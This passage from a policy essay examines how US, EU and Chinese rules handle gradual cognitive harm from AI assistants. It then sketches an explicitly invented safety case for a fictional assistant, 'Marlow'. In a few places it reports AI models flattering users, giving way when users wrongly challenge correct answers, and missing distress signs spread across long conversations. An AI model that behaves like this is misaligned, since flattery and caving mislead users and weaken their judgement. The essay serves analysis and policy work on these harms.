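The law passed the California Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Even OpenAI supported it, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. In June, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed a companion bill unless legislators amended it, though it called the bill an important step in the right direction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that nobody knows the full effects of people turning to AI in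 place of human company, but the law does not require companies to follow children for long enough to find out.

### What other states require

Since November 2025, New York has required companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts that users express to companion chatbots. The law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it may not cover an assistant sold for office work. Washington's House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, adds limits on techniques that manipulate minors into prolonging an emotional relationship with a chatbot. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that both states require a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to a machine.

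A company can satisfy rules like these and still miss people in trouble. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) point out in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* that the Californian and New York requirements cover only people who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With three mental health support workers, they scripted conversations in which a user asks for everyday help while mentioning five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They gave six AI models the signs either in a single message or spread over 21 turns.

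When the signs came together, four of the models met the support workers' standard in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the same signs were spread out, the figure fell to between 3% and 6%. Two models from the AI company Anthropic did much better, at 68% to 97% and 59% to 87%. Other clinicians might have set a different standard, but Peart and colleagues used the same signs in both versions, so the drop is convincing. A loss of skill would be even harder to detect this way, because requests for drafts don't look alarming, even when there are a hundred of them.

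The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that looking for such patterns to comply with Senate Bill 243 may require companies to analyse and keep sensitive information about users' mental health.

AI companies have tried to influence what the states require. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes six bills from early 2026 that closely resembled a new law in Oregon but were easier on companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have spared companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also limited users' ability to sue, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general, and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child.

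Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaiian text at a hearing. The similar wording suggests that somebody coordinated the bills, but it does not prove that Google wrote them or asked for the exemptions. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. A trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI objected to the wording on children, arguing that Hawaii's version could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about how people use their products.

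An exemption for built-in chatbots would matter a great deal for cognitive safety. The grant writer may rely more on a word processor that offers to write her next paragraph than on a chatbot she has to open separately.

Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* calls on Congress to require notices that chatbots are not sentient, ban game-like rewards for minors, and require procedures for handling questions about self-harm. It also calls for "evidence-backed" guidelines for how AI interacts with minors. Of these measures, only the guidelines could cover a gradual loss of skill, and only if someone had already gathered evidence of it.

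Tennessee's Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act makes the public responsible for part of that work. It commissions a state study of chatbot regulation and imposes no rules directly, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

### Congress and the argument over a duty of care

As introduced in 2025, two federal bills would restrict children's access to companion chatbots. The GUARD Act would make companies check users' ages and bar minors from AI companions, while the CHAT Act would require a parent's consent. Neither would make a company measure its product's effects. The CHATBOT Act, proposed in April 2026, would require companies to build "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

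The House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety bills on 29 June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes four rival proposals that a Senate committee advanced in August. Several senators had called the House package "toothless".

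At the end of November, federal law still did not specifically require companies to test chatbots for harm to children. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that Congress should impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The advocacy group wants companies to demonstrate that care by evaluating their products' safety for minors and publishing the results. It argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises, and that teenagers may move to the chatbots with the fewest safeguards.

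The group also points to Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while its technology attracted bids starting at $20 million. Lawsuits are a weak substitute for testing if the company has no money left when the harm is discovered.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, recommends transparency, better parental controls, more research funding and specific safeguards for documented harms such as suicidal conversations. It opposes age checks for everyone, time limits and rules based on "nebulous" definitions of harm. Ambrose also worries about companies having to follow different rules in every state. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced across the states this year.

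The disagreement over definitions matters most for slow cognitive harm. A duty to prevent "reasonably foreseeable" harm could come to cover lost skills as the evidence improves, without a new law. But companies could not easily tell in advance which losses counted, as Ambrose complains. Her own approach would be clearer, but requiring safeguards against documented harms gives companies no reason to document new ones. Research funding would help, provided outside researchers could get the companies' data. Ambrose also advises legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy". The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make that advice hard to accept, at least as a reason to leave sycophancy alone.

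A duty of loyalty would go further than a duty of care. It requires lawyers, for example, to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, introduced in 2025, would apply the idea to chatbots by forbidding designs that significantly conflict with users' best interests. A company that knew a setting was bad for pupils' writing but kept it to increase use might well breach such a duty. But somebody would have to prove what the company knew, so companies would again benefit from "strategic ignorance".

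Nearly all these proposals protect only children, but EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, the model for the New Jersey liability bill, covers users of every age.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers a system only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator has to show all of this, and the company does not have to show anything in advance.

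An assistant that writes a draft because its user asked for one has not manipulated her. Sycophancy is a harder case, because if a company trains a model on users' ratings and the model learns to flatter them, lawyers could dispute whether the flattery is "purposefully" manipulative. A related ban on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty may be more useful for children, since the Act's introductory text includes harms that accumulate over time.

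The Act also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, the systems that assistants run on. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on public health or on society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Companies that follow it give the European Commission a report explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, so they bear some of the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

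The EU AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A general decline in people's ability to write or reason would surely affect society, but it may not qualify, because a much weaker model can already write a schoolchild's essay. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. A company has to examine the effect on users' skills only if the company itself identifies it as a systemic risk.

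The EU's Digital Services Act might work better for harms that develop slowly. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They must act on what they find, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the Commission has designated them.

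OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. In early 2026, the European Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. A designation might cover only the search feature, and not the essays and applications that people write with the rest of ChatGPT. It is also not obvious that poor writing is a matter of "mental well-being".

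China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules published in December 2025, which covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. A company would have to submit a security assessment when it launched such a service and again when the service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It could not design the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them addicted. It would also have to watch for signs of dependence, intervene when it found them, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

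The draft therefore covered a harm that builds up over months, for adults as well as children. But it described emotional dependence, whereas the grant writer depends completely on her assistant without having any particular feelings about it.

| Rule | What the company must show or do | When | Who judges, and by what standard | Does it reach slow cognitive harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, Senate Bill 243** | Have and publish a procedure for suicidal content | Now, with annual reports from July 2027 | State office receives reports; users can sue | No |
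| **California, Adam's Law** | Assess and reasonably reduce listed harms to children | Before release, from July 2027 | Auditors check compliance from 2029; prosecutors and harmed children can sue | Flattery and emotional reliance, but not lost skills |
| **New York** | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts | Since November 2025 | The state enforces it | No |
| **Washington** | Follow similar rules and avoid manipulating minors emotionally | From January 2027 | The state and users can enforce it | Emotional dependence in minors only |
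| **GUARD and CHAT bills** | Check ages, then exclude minors or obtain a parent's consent | Not in force | Federal and state authorities would enforce them | No measurement of any effect |
| **Duty of care or loyalty** | Prevent foreseeable harm, or serve users' best interests | Proposed | Mostly courts, after a complaint | Possibly, if courts count lost skills |
| **EU ban on manipulation** | Nothing in advance | Since February 2025 | A regulator must show significant harm | Only if manipulation causes it |
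| **EU duties for advanced models** | Assess systemic risks and keep them acceptable | Before and after release | European Commission | Possibly, if the company identifies the risk |
| **EU Digital Services Act** | Assess risks to well-being every year | After designation | Independent auditors and the Commission | Possibly, for designated services |
| **China's 2025 draft** | Submit a security assessment and monitor dependence | At launch and as the service grows | Government regulators | Emotional dependence, but not lost skills |

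### Evidence for promised benefits

For years, American consumer law has required companies to have evidence about how their products affect thinking, but only if they claim to improve it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, held in a 1972 case about Pfizer's sunburn treatment that a seller needs a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it. The FTC can win a case by showing that the seller lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, without proving the claim false.

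How much evidence a seller needs depends on the claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would expect. Health claims generally require "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which often means randomised trials.

Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, shows how this works for a cognitive product. Its maker, Lumos Labs, advertised that playing for 10 to 15 minutes three or four times a week could improve people's performance at work and school and delay mental decline in old age. The FTC alleged that the company lacked the science to support these claims. Players got better at the games, but as Cash and colleagues explain, practice at a cognitive task rarely improves much else. In January 2016, Lumos Labs settled for $2 million and agreed not to make such claims again without proper human trials.

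The company behind Prevagen, a memory supplement based on a protein first found in jellyfish, had a trial in which 218 adults took either Prevagen or a placebo for 90 days and completed nine computerised tasks. The Prevagen group as a whole did not improve significantly more than the placebo group on any task. Researchers then ran more than 30 further analyses of smaller groups, and the company advertised some of the favourable results.

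If a pill does nothing and researchers make 30 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A few good results among many comparisons are therefore weak evidence that a pill works. The FTC and New York sued Prevagen's maker in January 2017, and in December 2024 a federal court ordered the company to stop claiming that the supplement improves memory. Prevagen stayed on sale during the almost eight-year case because the dispute concerned only what the company could say about it.

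The same doctrine applies to AI companies. If a company advertises that its study mode helps pupils learn, it needs evidence from pupils who have stopped using the assistant. If it promises only better grant applications, comparing assisted with unassisted applications would be enough.

### No claim, no evidence

The evidence a company needs depends largely on what it claims. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted GPT-4 raised pupils' practice scores but lowered their exam scores. An advertisement that the tool "improves learning" would be deceptive. One that mentioned only the practice scores would be accurate, though the FTC could still object if parents took it to mean that their children would learn more. A company that mentioned neither learning nor practice would need no evidence.

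A seller must support any benefit it claims, but nobody has to disprove a harm the seller never mentions. This is reasonable because a seller can drop claims it can't support, while nobody could test a product for every conceivable harm. That justification is much weaker once randomised trials have found a particular harm in a similar product, because a company could then test for that harm.

A company that makes no false claim can still break the law in two ways. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive if it makes an advertisement misleading. The FTC can also act against an unfair practice, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. All three would be difficult to show for a gradual loss of skill. The company would say that the grant writer could have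 avoided the loss by writing her own drafts, and the FTC would have to answer that she had no way of knowing she needed to.

The FTC can also demand information. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children.

Such FTC orders could reveal studies that a company has kept private, as lawsuits did with Meta's Project Mercury. But they can only uncover evidence that already exists, so if a company has never tested how well its customers write after a year of using its assistant, the FTC can learn only that the company hasn't tested this.

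## What would a safety case for an everyday AI assistant claim?

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Even if a company had tested how well its customers write after a year with its assistant, it would still need to explain why the scores show that the product is safe, for which people and under what conditions. A company that has to submit a safety case bears both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

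### How engineers build a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to three British disasters: a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, a factory explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Railways, airlines and makers of medical equipment now use safety cases too. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, companies also use them to explain why a driverless car is safe enough for public roads.

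A safety case starts with a top claim. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump, for which the top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". This means little until the engineers define its terms, which they call giving the context. They name the pump's design document and define routine use as the use described in the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means they have reduced the risk from every known hazard to as low as reasonably practicable. In British practice, engineers can stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

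The engineers then choose an argument that divides the top claim into sub-claims. For the pump, they argue that it is safe if they have controlled each of its three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. They keep dividing until they can support each sub-claim directly with evidence, such as a test result.

The argument matters because evidence rarely proves a claim by itself. A test might show that the pump delivers the right dose at room temperature, but this supports the claim only if patients keep the pump at that temperature. Hawkins's method draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who said in the 1950s that a good argument includes the reason the data support the claim and the exceptions that would defeat it.

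### From reactors to chatbots

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposed a similar duty for the makers of advanced AI. A company would have to present "affirmative" evidence that it keeps each type of risk below a threshold set by a regulator, and a lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. For example, the paper suggests a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from biological weapons made with AI. The evidence could concern the model's answers, its internal workings, how the company trained it, and the company's security and emergency plans. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explored how developers could use the engineers' format for the most capable models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

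*Affirmative safety* proposes its approach only for high-risk AI, so applying it to an everyday assistant goes beyond the paper. A risk threshold of 1 in 100,000 would be far too strict for a small fall in writing scores. But a safety case works for an insulin pump as well as a reactor, and a company can write a shorter one with looser limits for a less dangerous product. Many everyday assistants also run on models whose makers already assess the risk of catastrophe, though those assessments seldom cover effects on the user's mind. *Brainrot* finds that AI safety research rarely addresses lost skills or addiction, and Feakins and colleagues note that some definitions of AI safety leave out the psychological harm that sycophancy could cause.

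Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers tend to write a safety case just before release, arguing that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made good decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument. The equivalent decision for an assistant is how to train it. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, criticise training models on users' immediate ratings, which may reveal little about whether an interaction strengthens or weakens the user's abilities. A safety case for an assistant should therefore explain what the company rewarded the model for.

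*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found three common weaknesses. The studies often claimed that a system was no worse than an alternative without showing that the alternative was safe or saying how much worse would be too much. Many did not say how recent, independent or complete their evidence was. At most 10% connected their claims to monitoring after release. A safety case for an everyday assistant could easily have all three weaknesses.

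### A top claim with its terms filled in

Suppose a company sells an assistant called Marlow (the product and all its figures below are invented). The top claim in its safety case could be "Marlow 5.2 is acceptably safe for the thinking of adults who use it for up to ten hours a week for a year, compared with using a search engine." The company would then define each term. A broader claim, such as "Marlow is cognitively safe," would be too vague to test.

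| Term | Definition for Marlow | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Version 5.2 on its default settings | The company could test a careful study mode and sell something else |
| **Users** | People aged 18 and over, with separate results for students | Good results from casual users could hide losses among people who are still learning |
| **Amount of use** | Up to ten hours a week, with Marlow drafting up to half of what people write | A trial of ten minutes a day could seem to cover people who use Marlow all day |
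| **Comparison** | Similar people using a search engine with AI answers switched off | The company could pick a comparison group whose skills are also declining |
| **Tolerable loss** | An average of 3 points out of 100 on tests taken without AI, and at most 2 extra people in 100 whose scores fall by 15 points or more | The company could report "no significant harm" from a trial too small to find any |
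| **Period** | One year of use, with another test three months after people stop | The trial could end before the harm appeared |

The claim covers only cases that fit these definitions. If a quarter of Marlow's customers use it for more than ten hours a week, the company has shown nothing about them. Lee and colleagues describe claims that hold only within tested limits. They pair these claims with a way to detect when the system exceeds those limits and make it safe. Marlow's maker could count its heaviest users and either test heavier use or, until it has, offer those users less complete drafts.

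### Six sub-claims

Research on harm from AI provides a starting list of hazards. Denton and colleagues describe risks to thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of control over their lives. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 54 of 695 failures involving AI agents as unhealthy dependency, which forms through repeated use. That figure doesn't measure how common dependency is among ordinary users, but it is a good reason to include dependency on the list.

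The table divides the top claim into six sub-claims. The last column lists what would prove each one wrong. It matters most because a company that can't say this hasn't made a testable claim.

| Sub-claim | Hazard | Design measure | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skills:** people who use Marlow lose no more than the tolerable amount | Marlow does the work that people would otherwise practise | It offers to comment on a user's own attempt before writing a draft | A trial shows an average loss above 3 points, or too many large losses |
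| **Self-judgement:** users overestimate their unassisted scores by at most 3 points more than the comparison group | Polished work makes people think they are more capable than they are | It offers occasional exercises without help and shows users their results | The gap between users' predictions and their scores is larger than this |
| **Beliefs:** users accept at most 2 more false statements in 100 than the comparison group | Marlow repeats errors, flatters users or gives way when they are wrong | The company trains it to keep to a correct answer under pressure and give reasons | Users accept more false statements, or become surer of their own mistaken ones |
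| **Stopping:** of users who try to go two weeks without Marlow, at most 5 in 100 give up because they can't cope | Asking Marlow becomes a habit, and users lose confidence | It has a pause button and sends no messages urging people to return | More than 5 in 100 give up for this reason |
| **Vulnerable people:** children cannot use the adult version, and people in a mental health crisis get safe replies | Children never learn a skill, or Marlow feeds a delusion | The company checks ages and trains Marlow to stop validating delusions and suggest help | Testers posing as children get in, or test conversations produce dangerous replies |
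| **Detection and repair:** the company detects a loss of skill within six months and corrects the cause within another month, and users recover within three more | A loss grows slowly, or an update makes it worse | The company tests a random sample of users and can restore an earlier version | Auditors add a simulated decline to the data and the company misses it, or users do not recover |

Testing the model alone would not be enough to support the sub-claim about beliefs. According to *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), chatbots often wrongly admit to mistakes when a user challenges them. The company can test for this automatically by disputing thousands of correct answers. But a model that stands by its correct answers may still not persuade users, so the company must also find out what they believe.

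The sub-claim about stopping concerns people who try to stop using the assistant and can't. It doesn't cover people who simply want to keep a useful tool, as most would a washing machine. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, dependent users described asking AI for help before thinking about a problem, and some questioned whether they could succeed without it. These reports don't establish that their abilities had declined, but they are relevant because someone who feels unable to cope alone may not stop, even if she would manage well.

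Protecting people with mental illness is harder than excluding children. The company doesn't know who is ill, and asking everyone about their diagnoses would be intrusive and would shut out many people whom Marlow helps. The protection therefore has to apply to everybody. The company should test it with long conversations in which the signs appear gradually, because Peart and colleagues found that most of the models they tested missed signs spread over many messages. If the company left people with serious mental illness out of its trials, it should say that it has no evidence about how a year of use affects their skills.

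The deadlines for detecting a loss of skill have to be short enough to keep the loss within the limit. Suppose an update makes people lose half a point a month and the company's tests can detect a loss of 2 points or more. If the company tests users every three months, it will miss a loss of 1.5 points in month three and find a loss of 3 points in month six. If it corrects the problem in month seven, users will have lost 3.5 points, and the company will have exceeded its limit even though it met its deadlines. With monthly tests, it would find the loss in month four and correct it in month five, at 2.5 points.

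Monitoring must also measure results separately for tasks that are easy to hand to AI. FutureEd reports that the decline in learning on the commercial mathematics platform appeared only in problems of this kind. An average across all problems might have hidden it.

### One branch in full: a student's essays

The 3-point limit for adults would be too generous for a first-year university student who uses Marlow to help her write an essay every two weeks, because she is supposed to be improving. If students who work without AI improve by 6 points over the year, a 3-point loss would cancel half of that progress. The company therefore sets a limit of 1.5 points for students.

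The comparison group is essential. If students with Marlow improved by 4 points, the company could truthfully advertise that their writing got better, even though they would still be 2 points behind the comparison group, which exceeds the limit.

The claim for this branch is: "First-year students who have Marlow for a year write essays without AI that score no more than 1.5 points below those of students who had only a search engine." The argument is that students learn to write by planning, drafting and revising, so Marlow will do little harm if it leaves those tasks to them. This produces four smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

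1. Marlow's study mode leaves most of the writing to the student. In tests with 1,000 typical requests, including attempts to trick it, the study mode supplies a paragraph ready to hand in fewer than ten times.
2. Students mostly stay in study mode. The company's records show how often they switch to the ordinary version, and a confidential survey asks whether they use other chatbots.
3. Students who had access to Marlow write nearly as well alone. A randomised trial ends with essays written under supervision, which teachers mark without knowing who had Marlow.
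4. The result also holds for weaker students, for people writing in a second language and for other kinds of essay. The company reports separate results for each.

The trial in the third claim measures the outcome directly, but the company still needs the first two claims because it can't repeat a year-long trial for every update. If it knows why the first trial went well, it can tell which updates put the result in doubt. For example, a button that turns notes into a finished essay would do so, but a new voice probably wouldn't.

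The first claim's design has some support. The Hechinger Report describes the work of Meyer, a researcher who believes students would generally learn more by writing a first draft alone and then getting feedback from AI. Meyer tested this kind of feedback with 200 German high school students. A version of Marlow based on this idea would ask for the student's draft before commenting on it.

But students may not keep using the study mode. Suppose the 60% who keep using it end the year 1 point behind the comparison group, while the 40% who switch to the ordinary version end it 5 points behind. The average loss is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 5), or 2.6 points, and the claim fails. The students who switched are still customers, so the company can't leave them out, even if they were less motivated to begin with and used the product in a way it didn't intend.

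Some of the evidence for the third claim is encouraging, but it is far from sufficient. When Contractor and Reyes had students write again a week later without AI, those who had used it earlier explained the topic and argued about it more clearly than those who had not. They had learned more about the topic, which helps anyone write about it. The study does not show how a year of writing essays with AI affects a student's writing on new subjects.

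Essays written with AI are even less useful as evidence. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) reports that students on a computing course who used AI averaged 14.83 out of 16, compared with 14.50 for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The students chose whether to use AI, and nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so there was little room for a difference to appear. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a study in which a ChatGPT group's writing scores rose, but the students' image of the second-language writers they hoped to become weakened. Thomas and Huntley (2026), in *A cynical pilot study on AI-assisted university student writing development*, followed 93 Japanese university students for a semester. They consider it an open question whether AI improves students' skills or just their finished essays.

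Once the company has drafted its argument, it should look for ways to defeat it. Hawkins distinguishes rebuttals, which contradict a claim, from undercutting challenges, which break the link between a claim and its evidence. A trial that found a 4-point loss would be a rebuttal. An undercutting challenge might be that students in the comparison group secretly used another assistant. Suppose Marlow and the other assistant each lower a student's score by 3 points, and half the comparison group used the other assistant. The comparison group's average would fall by 1.5 points, so the trial would find a gap of only 1.5 points and Marlow would pass.

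The company's answer to that challenge, such as records showing that few students cheated, belongs in a separate part of the case. Hawkins recommends separating the argument about risk from the reasons for trusting the evidence, because mixing the two produces long documents in which readers lose track of the main point. He also recommends a third part about how people operate the system. This part could require any university that buys Marlow to set at least one supervised essay each term, so that lecturers notice students who can't write alone.

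### Compared with what?

Whether Marlow passes can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose four groups of adults take the same writing test after a year. Those who worked from books and notes average 70 points, those who used a search engine 68, those who used the previous version of Marlow 66, and those who used the new version 65.5. If the largest allowed loss is 3 points, the new version fails against books and notes (a loss of 4.5 points) but passes against the search engine (2.5) and the previous version (0.5).

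For most adults, Marlow's users should be compared with people who use a search engine, which is the more realistic alternative. Few adults would work without any AI or search engine if Marlow disappeared, and it would be unfair to blame Marlow for a loss of skill they would have suffered anyway. A comparison with people who use neither shows Marlow's effect on skills most clearly, and it should be used for children learning to write, because a school can easily have them write with pen and paper.

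Comparing each update with the previous version is quick and useful, and Lee and colleagues give "at least as safe as the previous deployed version" as an example of a claim about AI. If the company relies on this comparison alone, small losses can accumulate. Six updates in a year, each causing a 1-point loss, would leave users with a total loss of 6 points, although every update would pass a 3-point limit. The company should therefore add up the estimated losses since its last full trial and run a new trial before the total reaches the limit.

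### Can users trade a skill for a benefit?

Marlow's maker would probably argue that the assistant's benefits should count too. The dyslexic man who can finally write to his landlord has benefited, even if his spelling gets worse. A rule that excluded such benefits would lead the company to make Marlow less helpful. British safety engineers already consider benefits indirectly, since they don't require a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

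But if gains can cancel losses after the results are known, a company can excuse almost anything. Suppose 90% of users gain 2 points and 10% lose 15. The average is a gain of 0.3 points, but one user in ten has suffered a serious loss. Weighing time saved against lost judgement is even harder, because there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. It would be better to consider the benefits when setting the limits, before anyone knows the results, and then apply them strictly. The product in this example would fail the limit on large losses.

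Someone also has to accept whatever risk remains. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. An oil company may lose a platform if its risk owner decides wrongly. If Marlow weakens people's writing, its maker keeps their subscriptions and may even gain more, so it has little incentive to set its own limits.

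Adults can sometimes accept a loss for themselves. The grant writer might see Marlow's results, decide that she would rather spend her evenings with her family, and let Marlow write every draft. Refusing to let her would be paternalistic, since people make similar decisions about cars and calculators. However, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that language models risk a broader loss than calculators, across reasoning, writing and judgement.

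Her choice is a good reason to let her have full drafts only if she knows roughly what she is likely to lose and can change her mind. She can't judge that loss if using Marlow has made her overestimate her own ability, so her consent counts only if the sub-claim about self-judgement holds. She also needs to keep enough judgement to notice if the trade stops being worth it.

A company could abuse this exception by having every new customer tick a box accepting any loss of skill, and then excluding them all from the results. Marlow's safety case should therefore count everyone in the main result. It could report separately on people who saw the figures and actively chose full drafts, and a regulator could allow a larger loss for that group.

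### Paper safety

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe aboard Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found the safety case "riddled with errors".

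In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Nimrod safety case had left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. None of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod had helped to write the case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", meaning documents that reassure people without making anything safer.

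Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is the safety case method itself. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always find evidence that something is safe, whether or not it is. People who set out to prove a system safe will look for supporting evidence and interpret what they find in its favour, a tendency called confirmation bias. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, and she would not certify a product based on one. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

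An AI company would be especially prone to it. Its staff probably use the assistant every day and like it, and any harm is too gradual for them to see. If a trial went badly, they could find a reason to blame the test, much as Meta dismissed the results of its Project Mercury experiment.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. Hawkins proposes that engineers stop after each step of the argument to search for rebuttals and undercutting challenges. A company can strengthen this process by registering its limits and tests before it sees any results, reporting every trial it starts, and paying a separate team to argue that the product is unsafe. That team's bonus should depend on finding real problems,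 even if those problems delay the release.

In a post to an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) preferred to make companies follow a set process. She said this is not subject to confirmation bias because nobody selects what to tell the regulator. That goes too far, since a company could follow the process and still recruit unusually diligent students for its trial. But giving companies fewer choices would help. A regulator could require every company to run the same core tests of unassisted skill, and the safety case would then explain how the results apply to a particular product and its users.

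Haddon-Cave still considers well-written safety cases invaluable. He recommended calling them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them not to assume that the product is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod's failings. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written with the people who operate the equipment. Yet Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that safety cases for offshore platforms are now 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers they protect will read one.

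Marlow's users and their teachers are the people with practical experience of it. A lecturer could have told the company that students would switch out of study mode the night before a deadline. The safety case should make its main argument in a few pages that a lecturer or parent can follow, with the data published separately for researchers.

The company also has to keep the case up to date. In testimony that the MIT Energy Initiative published after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Leveson warned that when nothing has gone wrong for a while, people commonly assume risk is falling and relax their precautions. If Marlow's users lost skill slowly, nothing would seem wrong to its maker for a long time. The case should therefore list the events that require a new review, such as a new default setting, a sharp rise in hours of use or a published trial that finds harm from a similar product.

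An outside reviewer can catch some of what the company misses, but the Nimrod's safety case also had an outside reviewer, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the procedure, not whether the argument was right. Whoever reviews Marlow's case should read some of the students' unassisted essays as well as the company's account of how it marked them.

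## What studies would show that an AI assistant does not harm thinking?

A small, cheap study would do very little to support the claim Marlow's maker makes about adults. The company could recruit 30 people, give half of them Marlow for a month, find no statistically significant difference in their unassisted writing, and announce that Marlow is safe. But a study this small would probably miss even a large loss of writing ability.

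In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) had 30 adults do eight sessions of puzzles, reading and similar tasks over four weeks, 15 of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group was faster or more accurate at several of the tasks, but the two groups' changes in score on four parts of a standard intelligence test did not differ significantly. The trial was meant to test whether ChatGPT improves people's abilities, and a company would be wrong to cite it as evidence that ChatGPT does no damage, because it was too small. With 15 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores has a margin of error of about 0.7 standard deviations, so even if the groups had tied exactly, ChatGPT could have lowered scores by the equivalent of 10 IQ points. Adjusting for people's starting scores would narrow that range, but probably not enough to rule out a serious loss.

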